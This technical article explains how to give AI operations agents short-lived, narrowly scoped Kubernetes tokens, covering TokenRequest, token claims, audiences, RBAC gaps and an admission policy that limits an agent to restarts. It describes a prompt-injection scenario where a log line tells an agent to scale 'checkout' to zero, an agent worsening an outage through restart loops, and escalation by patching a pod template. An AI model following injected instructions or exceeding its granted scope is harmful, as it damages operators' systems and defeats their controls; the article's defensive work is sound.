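# Short-lived Kubernetes credentials for AI agents: issuing, leasing and revoking service-account tokens under RBAC

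## Kubernetes credentials and why an AI agent should not hold a permanent one

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software packaged in containers across many machines. It chooses a machine for each container, restarts containers that crash and replaces old versions with new ones. *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 82% of container users run Kubernetes in production.

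Operations teams have begun to give AI agents some of the work of maintaining Kubernetes clusters. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent that investigates a failing application needs a credential to access the cluster. The agent can do anything that credential permits, even when it is mistaken or someone else is controlling it. The common remedy is to issue a credential with few permissions for one task and revoke it afterwards, which helps more with some failures than with others.

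### The cluster and its three checks

A cluster is the group of machines, called nodes, that one Kubernetes installation manages. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs on a node is a pod, which is one container or a few that belong together. Pods are disposable, and people seldom create them by hand. Instead, they write a Deployment, an object that specifies which software to run and how many copies, and Kubernetes keeps that many pods running. Namespaces divide a cluster's objects into named groups, often one for each team or application.

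Every request to read or change any of this goes to the API server, whether it comes from an engineer's terminal, a pod or an agent. The Kubernetes documentation describes three checks, made in order. Authentication establishes who is calling, and a caller who fails it gets an HTTP 401 error. Authorization decides whether that caller may perform the requested action on the object, and a refusal returns a 403. A cluster can run several authorization modules, and approval from any one of them is enough. Admission then examines the object the caller wants to write, and a single refusal stops the request.

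Admission control does not act on requests that only read. For an agent that mostly reads logs, authorization is therefore the API server's last check. If the agent may read a pod's logs, no admission policy can withhold a sensitive line from them.

A service account is the identity that Kubernetes provides for software. It is an object in the cluster and belongs to one namespace, whereas Kubernetes keeps no such object for human users. Programs outside the cluster can also use service accounts, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains. Each namespace starts with a service account named "default", and pods run under it unless their author chooses another. The default account starts with almost no permissions. If someone grants it more to get one program working, every other pod that runs under it gets those permissions too.

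To act as a service account, a program puts the account's token in the header of its request. The token is signed text in the standard JSON Web Token format, and the API server verifies the signature, among other checks. It is also a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy and can reach the API server over the network can use it to act as the service account.

Role-based access control (RBAC), the authorization method that concerns agents most, determines what the service account may do. An administrator writes a Kubernetes role, which lists verbs such as "get" or "patch" and the resources they apply to, and then a binding, which attaches the role to an identity. A Role covers one namespace, while a ClusterRole can cover the whole cluster. Permissions only add up, and Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that there are no "deny" rules. Giving an agent a narrow role therefore doesn't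 restrict it if an old binding still gives the same service account a broad one.

### An agent in the namespace "shop"

Suppose an online store runs in the namespace "shop", where the Deployment "web" serves its pages. When "web" starts to fail, an agent lists the pods and reads their logs and events (short records of what happened to an object, such as a failed health check). If a restart seems likely to help, the agent may restart "web". Its role grants only the permissions these tasks need. Kubernetes has no verb for restarting, so the role must let the agent edit the Deployment, which allows more than a restart.

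If an investigation takes twenty minutes and "web" fails once a week, the agent needs its token for 20 of the 10,080 minutes in a week, about 0.2% of the time. A permanent token also grants access to the cluster for the rest of the week.

The agent can do harm with its credential just by being wrong. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha (2026) describes an agent that makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a deployment when the fault is in a downstream database. Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. This judgement is plausible, but the preprint, by a single independent researcher, reports no measurements. A shorter token lifetime does little to prevent such loops, since a restart takes one request and even a twenty-minute token allows many. A narrower scope keeps the mistake inside "web", but neither limit blocks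 harmful restarts while allowing useful ones.

An outsider can also manipulate the agent through the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart. In one of Narasimha's scenarios, an attacker who already controls a workload in the cluster writes a log line containing an instruction to free capacity by scaling the "checkout" service to zero. An attacker may not need that access to target "shop", because web servers commonly log the address a visitor requests, and a visitor can request any address. Expiry does not prevent the attack, because the agent reads the hostile line during its investigation, while its token is valid. Limiting the role's scope does help, because if the role does not cover "checkout", the API server returns a 403 even when the model tries to follow the instruction.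 The attacker can still misuse what the role allows, for example by having the agent restart "web" at a bad moment or, if it has some channel to the outside, send out what it finds in the logs.

A token can leak even when the agent behaves well. The agent might print its settings while debugging and leave the token in a saved transcript, or a build process might copy the token into a container image. Short lifetimes are meant to limit this kind of harm. If somebody reads the transcript the next morning, a twenty-minute token will already have expired. The token's scope matters only if someone uses it before then.

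In the remaining case, an attacker takes over the machine or pod where the agent runs. Short lifetimes help little while the attacker has access, because each fresh token arrives on the same host and can be copied. The attacker may also be able to use the agent's own login to request more tokens. Expiry helps once the defenders have removed the attacker, because the stolen copies then stop working on their own. A narrow role limits the damage throughout.

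A permanent token is risky because someone who gets it through a leak or by taking over the agent can keep using it long afterwards. An expiring token with a broad role is hardly safer than a permanent one when the agent makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions in a log.

### How Kubernetes moved away from permanent tokens

Before version 1.22, Kubernetes gave every pod a token with no expiry date. The token came from a Secret, an object that stores passwords and keys, and anyone with permission to read Secrets in the namespace could copy it. Since 1.22, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each node, has fetched the pod's token through an API call named TokenRequest. This token lasts one hour by default, and the kubelet replaces it before it expires. The API server stops accepting it once the pod is gone.

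Kubernetes still created a permanent token for each new service account until version 1.24, and the existing tokens remained. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes a clean-up process that was introduced in version 1.29 and became stable in 1.30. Once a day, it marks as invalid any automatically created token that nobody has used for a year, and it deletes the token after another year without use. An administrator can change the period.

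The cleaner removes unused tokens, but it cannot distinguish the owner's use from a thief's, so it never removes a stolen token that the thief uses every few months. It also skips tokens that a pod still mounts and all tokens created by hand.

A permanent token is still easy to create by hand. The documentation for Kubernetes 1.36, one release behind the 1.37 announced in August (Kubernetes, 2026), explains how. A user creates a Secret of a certain type with an annotation naming the service account, and the control plane adds a token that never expires. The project advises against this. The temptation is strongest when an agent runs outside the cluster, as agents often do, on a laptop or a vendor's platform where no kubelet delivers fresh tokens. The project suggests that such programs get short-lived tokens through TokenRequest, but somebody still has to hold a credential that can make that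 call.

### Leaked and stolen credentials in practice

The best evidence that old credentials keep working comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. In autumn 2025 its researchers searched public GitHub repositories and public Docker Hub images for Kubernetes credentials and tested whether each match still worked. The working credentials gave access to 44 clusters. Four of the clusters had more than ten nodes, and one had more than 200, which GitGuardian took for a serious production environment. About 30% of the 44 clusters had been exposed for more than two years, and the oldest leak that still worked dated from 2021. Only a tenth of the leaked secrets were gone from the place where they had leaked.

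A leaked token can expose systems outside its own cluster. The researchers found one of the tokens in a public container image and used it to enter a cluster whose Secrets held working passwords for container registries. Those passwords gave access to private images on Docker Hub and to private GitHub organizations.

Forty-four is a small number compared with all the clusters in the world, but it is a minimum, because the search covered only two public sites. A more serious limit here is that the count combines service-account tokens with client certificates, which engineers use to log in, without a breakdown. GitGuardian also writes that Kubernetes tokens have no expiry date by default, which is true of tokens in Secrets but not of those from TokenRequest. An hour-long token built into an image in 2021 would have expired and failed the researchers' test, so it could not have been among the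 44. McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, repeated the figures in October 2026 alongside recommendations of the company's products. This shows a commercial interest in the finding but does not change the fact that the clusters were open.

Unit 42's *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments*, from April 2026, covers theft from running systems. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which, like GitGuardian, sells security products. In 2025, Unit 42 saw suspicious activity "related to potential service account token theft" in 22% of cloud environments. This figure needs more careful reading than GitGuardian's numbers because it counts signs of possible theft rather than confirmed cases.

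Unit 42 also reports a 282% increase in hostile operations against Kubernetes, including token theft. The figure is based on alerts from the company's own monitoring, which rose from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. December 2025 alone accounted for 275,210 alerts, which Unit 42 attributes to React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that became public that month. The increase is about 70% if only January to November of each year are compared. Fifty customer accounts produced 97.6% of the 2025 alerts, so the total may reflect problems at a few large customers more than a general trend. The figures do support the weaker claim that attackers who get into a pod routinely try to steal its token.

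Unit 42 links a mid-2025 intrusion at a cryptocurrency exchange to the North Korean state group Slow Pisces, also known as Lazarus. The attackers tricked a developer with a targeted email and gained persistent access to the developer's workstation. They used the developer's open, privileged cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster, built to expose the service-account token that Kubernetes mounted into it. The token belonged to a management account with broad permissions that the exchange's deployment automation used. With it, the attackers listed Secrets, worked on pods across namespaces and planted a backdoor in a production pod. They then moved into the exchange's cloud systems and financial infrastructure and stole millions.

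Unit 42 does not say that the token was permanent. An hour might have been enough to copy the Secrets and plant the backdoor, and both the copies and the backdoor would have remained after the token expired. The attackers needed the token's broad permissions. The agent's role in "shop" would have given them access to only some logs and one Deployment.

### From the token to the root credential

Instead of keeping a permanent token, the agent holds no cluster credential until "web" fails. It then authenticates to a broker, a service such as HashiCorp Vault or its open-source fork OpenBao. The broker uses TokenRequest to obtain a service-account token for the agent, with a time to live (TTL) of, for example, twenty minutes. The Kubernetes role bound to the service account determines what the agent can do with the token. The broker keeps a lease, which is its own record of what it issued, when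 that expires and what it must clean up afterwards. If the agent finishes early or starts to misbehave, an operator will want to revoke the token, making it unusable before it expires. This is difficult because Kubernetes has no direct command for cancelling a token from TokenRequest. The broker also needs a standing credential of its own to issue tokens. This root credential can produce tokens for other identities, so it is more valuable to a thief than any token the agent will hold.

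## How Kubernetes issues and checks a service-account token

Suppose "web" fails at nine in the morning and the broker needs a twenty-minute token for the agent. The role for this job belongs to a service account called "web-investigator" in the namespace "shop". The broker sends the API server a TokenRequest, an HTTP POST to `/api/v1/namespaces/shop/serviceaccounts/web-investigator/token`. The path includes the account's name, so each request can only produce a token for that account.

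The Kubernetes enhancement proposal *KEP-1205* (2019) introduced the TokenRequest call to replace permanent tokens. Those tokens never expired and could be read from Secrets. They also named no recipient, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender everywhere else. TokenRequest returns the token to the caller without storing a copy in the cluster, and the caller sets the token's lifetime and recipient in the request.

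### The request and the answer

The caller must authenticate like any other client, and RBAC must allow it the verb "create" on the resource "serviceaccounts/token". The broker has this permission, but the agent does not. Whoever can create tokens for an account can act as that account. A separate authorization module lets the kubelet request tokens, but only on behalf of pods running on its own node, and an admission check requires it to bind each token to a pod.

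For the agent, the broker could send this:

```json
{
  "apiVersion": "authentication.k8s.io/v1",
  "kind": "TokenRequest",
  "spec": {
    "audiences": ["https://kubernetes.default.svc.cluster.local"],
    "expirationSeconds": 1200,
    "boundObjectRef": {
      "apiVersion": "v1",
      "kind": "Secret",
      "name": "investigation-0900"
    }
  }
}
```

The `audiences` field lists the services the token is meant for, here only the API server. `expirationSeconds` is the lifetime the caller requests, here 1,200 seconds (twenty minutes). `boundObjectRef` ties the token to another object, here a Secret created for this one investigation. This field is optional, and without it the token depends only on the service account.

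The API server returns the same object with two values added, which Red Hat's *TokenRequest [authentication.k8s.io/v1]* lists as `token` and `expirationTimestamp`. To make the token, the server writes a set of statements called claims and signs them with the cluster's private key. Since version 1.36, a cluster can also use an external program for signing as a stable feature. Any edit to the token makes the signature invalid, so the agent can't change its expiry date or account name. Anyone with a copy of the token can still decode its contents. Someone who steals the private key can sign tokens without calling TokenRequest.

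### What the token contains

Decoded, the agent's token would look roughly like this. The values are invented, and the layout follows an example in the Kubernetes documentation.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://kubernetes.default.svc.cluster.local",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator",
  "aud": ["https://kubernetes.default.svc.cluster.local"],
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "nbf": 1791363600,
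  "exp": 1791364800,
  "jti": "5b0f6c1e-93a7-4d52-8c1b-2f7e60a4d918",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "shop",
    "secret": {
      "name": "investigation-0900",
      "uid": "c27d1f08-6b3e-4a95-b0d4-91e8735fa264"
    },
    "serviceaccount": {
      "name": "web-investigator",
      "uid": "0e94ab37-d1c6-4f28-a573-48b2c96de015"
    }
  }
}
```

- `iss`, the issuer, is a URL that identifies the cluster that signed the token.
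- `sub`, the subject, is the identity the token confers. The API server uses it as the username when it consults RBAC.
- `aud` is the audience list from the request. It matches the issuer here because a cluster uses its issuer URL as the API server's audience unless an administrator configures something else.
- `iat`, `nbf` and `exp` are the times at which the token was issued, becomes valid and expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The last two are 1,200 seconds apart.
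- `jti` is an identifier unique to this token. It lets an operator match a request in the audit log to the token behind it.
- `kubernetes.io` holds the private claims, which are specific to Kubernetes: the namespace, and the name and uid of both the service account and the bound object.

The token includes the service account's uid because names can be reused. If an administrator deletes "web-investigator" and later creates another account with that name, Kubernetes gives the new account a new uid, and tokens issued for the old account do not work for the new one.

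The token contains no permissions. The API server looks up the account's role on every request, so if an administrator removes the account's right to restart "web" at 9:05, a token the agent received at 9:00 no longer allows a restart.

The token also doesn't include the identity of the caller who requested it. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, a later proposal that made tokens easier to trace, explicitly left this out. Two agents with tokens for "web-investigator" therefore appear under the same username, whichever broker or person obtained the tokens for them. Giving each agent its own service account is the clearest way to tell them apart.

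### How long a token lasts

The shortest token lifetime a caller can request is ten minutes. Kubernetes set this minimum for tokens mounted in pods, and the explainer *Kubernetes service account tokens* reports that TokenRequest rejects anything shorter. The agent can therefore request a twenty-minute token, but not a two-minute token for a single restart. To end access before the token expires, someone has to revoke that access.

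The default token lifetime is usually one hour, and the administrator sets the maximum with the API server flag `--service-account-max-token-expiration`. According to the flag's official description, quoted in the blog post *kubernetes service account token* (2023), if a request exceeds the maximum, the API server issues a token with the maximum lifetime rather than rejecting the request.

Many administrators may never have set that maximum. According to Red Hat's feature request *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes distribution, leaves it at the default of 2^32 seconds, about 136 years. *KEP-1205* expected callers to request tokens valid for many years while they moved away from permanent ones, and its sample request is for 99,999 hours. TokenRequest therefore guarantees that a token will expire, but not that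 it will expire soon. On a cluster with the default maximum, the agent's token is short-lived only because the broker asked for twenty minutes.

The API server may also return a different lifetime from the one requested, so Red Hat tells clients to check the expiry in the response. A broker that records the requested lifetime can hold a lease that outlasts the token. The agent then gets a 401 during an investigation that the broker still lists as open. Nobody can extend a token after issue, because the expiry time is part of the signed text. An agent that needs more time must get a second token, and the first keeps working until it expires.

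The one-hour figure is misleading for tokens that Kubernetes mounts into pods. When Kubernetes introduced expiring tokens, many programs read their token only at startup, so they would have lost access after an hour. As a transitional measure, *KEP-1205* had the API server identify the standard request for a mounted token by its unusual duration, which is 3,607 seconds in current documentation. The API server makes the token valid for a year but reports only the requested duration to the kubelet. The kubelet still replaces the token after about 48 minutes, but a copy of the old one keeps working for up to a year, as long as the pod exists.

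The flag behind this, `--service-account-extend-token-expiration`, is on by default. *shoot serviceaccounts* confirms this for clusters run by the open-source manager Gardener. The cluster maximum does not limit the extension. In its hardening check 1.2.30, the security company Tenable recommends switching the flag off because a stolen token could otherwise remain valid for a long time. That is sound advice for a cluster whose programs reload their tokens. An administrator can find programs that do not, because the API server stores the original deadline in the token as a claim named `warnafter` and records any use after that deadline in its audit log and metrics.

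The extension does not affect the agent's token from the broker, because the broker requests a lifetime of 1,200 seconds, not 3,607. But if the agent runs in a pod on the cluster, Kubernetes by default also mounts a token into that pod, and this one may be valid for a year. This second token carries the permissions of the pod's service account. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on the pod prevents the mount.

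### What the API server checks

At 9:03 the agent requests the list of pods in "shop" and includes its token. The API server checks the token in several ways before applying RBAC, and returns a 401 if any check fails.

1. It verifies the signature with the cluster's public key. A token from another cluster fails here, as does one that somebody has edited.
2. It compares the current time with `nbf` and `exp`. A copy of the agent's token that turns up at 9:21 is too late.
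3. It compares `aud` with its own list of audiences. The flag reference in the Kubernetes documentation requires at least one match.
4. It looks up the service account and compares the uid with the one in the token.
5. If the token has a bound object, it looks that up as well. The object must exist and have the right uid. If somebody has started to delete it, the API server allows a short delay before it refuses the token.

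The first three checks need only the token, a key, a clock and the list of audiences. The last two depend on the current state of the cluster, so an operator can invalidate a token before it expires by deleting an object those checks depend on.

If all the checks succeed, the API server treats the caller as the user `system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator` and places it in three groups: all service accounts, the service accounts of "shop", and all authenticated users. Role bindings can refer to these groups, so the agent also gets any permissions granted to all service accounts, even if nobody intended them for this agent specifically.

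The API server does not check where a request comes from. Pod-bound tokens contain the name and uid of the pod's node, a feature that has been stable since version 1.32, but Kubernetes does not verify these details when someone uses the token. According to *KEP-4193*, they are included so that other services can compare them with their own information about the caller and detect a token replayed from a different machine. A thief who copies the token from the agent's pod to a laptop can therefore pass all of the API server's checks until the token expires or the pod is deleted.

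### Checking tokens elsewhere

Other services can also accept service-account tokens. Suppose the agent also queries a metrics service, and the broker has obtained a second twenty-minute token whose audience is that service. The metrics service can check this token in two ways.

The metrics service can send the token to the API server in a TokenReview call. The API server checks the token and returns the result, along with the username, groups and token identifier. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* describes how to set up the kubelet, one of Kubernetes' own components, to use the same call for tokens it receives. This method requires a connection to the API server, so the metrics service can't use it while the API server is down.

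A service can instead download the cluster's public keys and check the token's signature, times and audience offline. This works from anywhere and puts no load on the API server, but it can't detect that the service account or the bound object has been deleted. Suppose the agent finishes at 9:05 and somebody deletes the Secret that both tokens are bound to. The API server soon refuses the agent's token, but the metrics service keeps accepting the other until 9:20. With an eight-hour token, the gap would be most of a working day. Kubernetes requires services that need to know that the bound object still exists to use TokenReview.

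A short lifetime matters more when a service validates tokens offline than when the API server validates them, because expiry is the only limit the offline service checks. Reading the private claims offline is also risky, because the Kubernetes project has not documented their format outside the source code.

When the metrics service calls TokenReview, it should include its own audience. The example call in the Kubernetes documentation omits the audience, and the result lists the API server's. If the metrics service did the same, it would accept tokens meant for the API server and reject those meant for itself. Its developers might work around the rejections by having clients send their API server tokens, which the metrics service could then use against the cluster.

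### Binding to a Pod, a Secret or a Node

A token can be bound to a Pod, a Secret or a Node. Red Hat lists only Pods and Secrets, but binding to a Node has been stable since Kubernetes 1.33, according to Kubernetes' *feature gates*, a table of optional features by version.

Binding the token to a Pod suits an agent that runs each investigation in a new pod of its own, in the "shop" namespace under the "web-investigator" account. When the investigation ends and Kubernetes deletes the pod, the token stops working without any further step. An agent on a laptop or a vendor's platform can't use this binding because it has no pod in the cluster. An agent in another namespace can't use it either, because *KEP-1205* requires the pod to be in the same namespace as the service account.

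For an agent outside the cluster, a Secret is the better object to bind a token to. Kubernetes stored the old permanent tokens inside Secrets, but here the Secret can be empty because it is used only for revocation. Deleting it invalidates the tokens bound to it. If each investigation has its own Secret, an operator can cut off one agent while others keep working under the same service account. Without a bound object, the operator would have to delete the service account, which stops all of them. The drawback is that whoever manages these Secrets needs permission to create and delete Secrets in "shop", where other Secrets may hold real passwords.

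Binding a token to a Node ties it to a machine. This suits software that belongs to that machine, such as a log collector that should lose access when an administrator removes the node from the cluster. It adds little for the agent in "shop", since a node normally stays in the cluster for weeks or months after any one investigation ends.

### What an audience prevents

Under the old scheme, an agent that showed its token to the metrics service gave that service the agent's full access to the cluster. The audience check prevents this. If an attacker takes over the metrics service and tries the agent's second token against the API server, the server rejects it with a 401.

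This protection is lost if the broker saves a request by asking for a single token with both audiences, which the API server would issue. The compromised metrics service could then use that token to restart "web". Red Hat notes that listing several audiences implies "a high degree of trust" between them. The protection also depends on the receiver checking `aud`. A service that checks the signature but ignores `aud` accepts any valid token from the cluster, including the one the agent uses for the API server.

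The audience check doesn't stop a thief who takes that API server token from the agent's memory or a saved transcript, because the thief wants to use it on the API server, which is the token's audience.

The audience also does not restrict a caller who is allowed to request tokens. Permission to create tokens for "web-investigator" covers every audience, and the caller names the one it wants in the request. This can give the caller access to systems outside the cluster. Kubernetes' *KEP-4412* (2024) mentions pods that use their service-account tokens to fetch secrets from a cloud provider's vault. If such a vault trusted "web-investigator", anyone in control of the broker could request a token with the vault as its audience and fetch any secrets the account may read there. The agent's role in "shop" would not limit this access, because the vault applies its own rules.

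### The node audience restriction

The API server also used to let kubelets request tokens for any audience, as long as some pod on the kubelet's node was using the service account. An attacker who had taken over one node could therefore obtain tokens for outside services that none of its pods had ever used.

The node audience restriction closes this gap by letting a kubelet request tokens only for audiences that pods on its node already use. A pod's definition can list an audience for a mounted token, and so can a storage driver that the pod relies on. The Kubernetes CSI documentation page *Token Requests* shows a driver that requests tokens for the audience "gcp". Installing such a driver adds its audiences to those a kubelet may request on every node where pods use the driver.

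An administrator can grant further audiences through RBAC with the verb `request-serviceaccounts-token-audience`. The rule lists the audience in the field that normally holds a resource type. An example rule in Kubernetes (2025) lets kubelets request the audience "my-registry-audience" for one service account, so that nodes can download container images without a stored password. A wildcard in that field permits every audience.

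The restriction is a beta feature and has been on by default since version 1.33. *KEP-4412* gives 1.32 as the version that turned it on by default, but the version table in Kubernetes' *feature gates* lists it as off in that release.

This audience restriction applies only to kubelets, which the API server recognizes by a username beginning with `system:node:` and membership in the group `system:nodes`. The broker authenticates under a different identity, so it can still request any audience for any account whose tokens it may create. To limit the broker in the same way, an administrator would have to write an admission policy that checks the audiences in each TokenRequest against an approved list.

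## What RBAC can and cannot limit

After the API server accepts the agent's token, RBAC compares the agent's request with the rules that apply to its username and three groups. RBAC checks the kind of object and the kind of operation, but not the content of the change. It therefore cannot limit an agent that may restart "web" to only the change that triggers a restart.

### How RBAC matches a request

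The API server reduces each request to a few attributes before it consults RBAC. Here are two requests the agent makes at 9:04, one to read a log and one to restart "web":

| Attribute | Reading a log | Restarting "web" |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | get | patch |
| API group | "" (core) | apps |
| Resource | pods | deployments |
| Subresource | log | none |
| Namespace | shop | shop |
| Name | web-7c9d5b6f8-k2x4p | web |

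The API server derives the verb from the HTTP request. Reading one object is "get", reading a collection is "list", and keeping the connection open to receive changes is "watch". Each object type belongs to an API group. Pods and Secrets are in the oldest group, whose name is an empty string. A subresource is a part or function of an object, such as a pod's log, that has its own address.

RBAC collects the rules from every binding that includes the agent's username or one of its groups. It allows a request if any one of those rules covers the verb, the API group and the resource, including any subresource. If the rule lists object names, the requested name must match too. RBAC does not combine parts of different rules, so permission to "list" pods and permission to "get" Secrets do not together grant permission to "list" Secrets.

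A rule for `pods` does not cover `pods/log`, so a role for reading logs must list the subresource explicitly. The wildcard `*` covers everything in its field, including subresources and any object types added to the cluster later. The Kubernetes documentation warns against it for that reason.

Because no rule can deny, an administrator can't write "every Deployment except checkout". The role has to list what the agent may touch.

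### Where a role applies

A Role and a ClusterRole are both lists of rules, and the binding mostly determines where those rules apply. A RoleBinding grants permissions only in its own namespace, even when it refers to a ClusterRole, whereas a ClusterRoleBinding grants them in every namespace. A company with twenty shops can therefore write one ClusterRole for its investigating agents and bind it in each namespace. If someone uses a ClusterRoleBinding by mistake, each of those agents can read logs across the whole cluster.

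Kubernetes does not let anyone change which role an existing binding refers to, so an administrator has to delete the binding and create another. The role's permissions can still change at any time, so a binding may later grant more than it did when it was created.

A binding identifies a service account by name and namespace and omits the uid that the account's tokens carry. If an administrator deletes "web-investigator" but leaves the binding in place, the old tokens stop working, but any new account with the same name and namespace gets the old permissions. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes the same problem for human users and recommends periodic reviews.

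### A Role for the agent in "shop"

This Role and its binding cover the agent's work:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: web-investigator
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
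  resourceNames: ["web"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: web-investigator
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: web-investigator
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: web-investigator
  namespace: shop
```

The last rule uses `resourceNames` to limit the agent to one Deployment. This doesn't work for logs, because Kubernetes gives each of a Deployment's pods a name with a random ending, and RBAC doesn't accept patterns such as `web-*` or labels in place of a name. The agent can therefore read the logs of every pod in "shop". If a payment service in the same namespace logs card details, the only remedy within RBAC is to move either the payment service or the Deployment to another namespace.

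RBAC also can't restrict the creation of an ordinary object by name, because the name may not exist yet when RBAC makes its decision. A rule that restricts "list" to one name works only if the client's query specifies that name.

Administrators can test the result with `kubectl auth can-i`, a command that asks the API server whether a caller may do something:

```
kubectl auth can-i list pods -n shop \
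  --as=system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator
```

The `--as` option requires permission to impersonate the account. Someone who has the agent's token can run the command with the token instead. All the questions below except the last concern the namespace "shop".

| Question after `can-i` | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| `list pods` | yes |
| `get pods --subresource=log` | yes |
| `list events` | yes |
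| `patch deployments.apps/web` | yes |
| `patch deployments.apps/checkout` | no |
| `patch deployments.apps/web --subresource=scale` | no |
| `delete pods` | no |
| `create pods` | no |
| `create pods --subresource=exec` | no |
| `list secrets` | no |
| `create serviceaccounts/web-investigator --subresource=token` | no |
| `list pods --all-namespaces` | no |

The rows where the answer should be "no" are more useful. The API server considers every binding, so an unexpected "yes" reveals an old grant that the new Role doesn't show.

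The command checks one permission at a time, but the danger often lies in a combination. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* presents a tool that draws permissions as a graph, because permissions that look harmless individually can together lead to control of the cluster. Giordano (2026), in *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains*, says that kube-linter, which checks configuration files for mistakes, finds wildcards and excessive access to Secrets but misses indirect routes to greater privileges. The Role above contains such a route, although every result in the table is as intended.

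### Why permission to restart "web" allows more than a restart

The command `kubectl rollout restart` restarts a Deployment's pods by editing its pod template, the part that describes the pods Kubernetes should run. It writes the current time into an annotation (a free-text note) called `kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt`. The timestamp serves only to change the template, because Kubernetes treats any template change as a new version and gradually replaces the old pods.

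RBAC checks only that the agent may "patch" the Deployment "web". That permission also lets the agent change the container image, which replaces the software that serves the store's pages, or set the number of copies to zero. Denying access to the "scale" subresource, as the table does, doesn't stop the agent from changing the number of copies, because that number is also a field of the Deployment itself.

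The pod template also specifies which service account the pods use and which Secrets they mount. Suppose the store's release software has a service account in "shop" that can change every Deployment there. Someone who controls the agent can make the "web" pods run under that account. A rule that lets the agent change a single Deployment therefore gives it, in effect, access to every service account and Secret in the namespace.

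The Kubernetes documentation gives the same warning about permission to create pods or the objects that manage them, and concludes that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak". Patching an existing Deployment has the same result, because Kubernetes creates new pods from the changed template.

### Allowing the restart and nothing else

One alternative is to withhold "patch" and let the agent delete pods. The Deployment replaces each deleted pod with one built from the unchanged template, so the agent can't alter the image or the service account. But RBAC can't limit deletion to the pods of "web", so the agent could delete any pod in "shop", including one that nothing will replace. It could also delete all copies of "web" at once, which a normal restart avoids.

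Permission to create "pods/eviction" is somewhat safer than permission to delete pods, because Kubernetes rejects an eviction that would leave fewer copies running than the team's PodDisruptionBudget requires. In either case, the role should omit "deletecollection", which removes many pods in one request.

The other way is to keep "patch" and check the content of the change. Kubernetes can do this with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, an admission policy that runs inside the API server. Its conditions are short expressions in CEL, the Common Expression Language. Narasimha gives an example that stops agents from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero or changing anything in the control plane's namespaces. It would not close the gap in "shop", because an agent under that policy can still change an image or a service account. A stricter policy could look like this:

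```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: web-restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-the-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator'
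  variables:
  - name: before
    expression: "oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
  - name: after
    expression: "object.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
  validations:
  - message: "The agent may not change the pods or their labels."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec &&
      object.spec.template.metadata.?labels ==
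      oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?labels
  - message: "The agent may change no annotation except restartedAt."
    expression: >-
      variables.after.all(k,
        k == 'kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt' ||
        (k in variables.before &&
         variables.after[k] == variables.before[k])) &&
      variables.before.all(k, k in variables.after)
  - message: "The agent may not scale, pause or reconfigure."
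    expression: >-
      object.spec.replicas == oldObject.spec.replicas &&
      object.spec.strategy == oldObject.spec.strategy &&
      object.spec.?paused == oldObject.spec.?paused &&
      object.spec.?minReadySeconds ==
      oldObject.spec.?minReadySeconds &&
      object.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds ==
      oldObject.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds &&
      object.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit ==
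      oldObject.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit
  - message: "The agent may not change the Deployment's metadata."
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?labels == oldObject.metadata.?labels &&
      object.metadata.?annotations ==
      oldObject.metadata.?annotations &&
      object.metadata.?ownerReferences ==
      oldObject.metadata.?ownerReferences &&
      object.metadata.?finalizers == oldObject.metadata.?finalizers
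---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: web-restart-only
spec:
  policyName: web-restart-only
  validationActions: ["Deny", "Audit"]
```

`oldObject` is the Deployment before the agent's patch, and `object` is the Deployment as it would be after it. The policy requires the two to match in everything that matters except the restart annotation. It compares pod labels because they can determine which network rules apply to a pod. The policy has no effect without the second resource, the binding.

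The API server enforces the policy on every request made as "web-investigator", including requests made with a stolen token. But the policy needs maintenance, because if a later Kubernetes version adds a field to Deployments outside the pod template, the agent can change that field until someone adds it to the policy.

`kubectl auth can-i` doesn't check admission policies, so it will still print "yes" for the patch. To test the policy, an administrator can use the agent's token to try a restart and an image change, both with `--dry-run=server`. The API server then runs all its checks without saving anything. It should accept the restart and reject the new image.

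For "shop", the patch with this policy seems better because the store stays up during a gradual restart. Deleting pods is simpler to set up and would be enough in a namespace that contains only "web".

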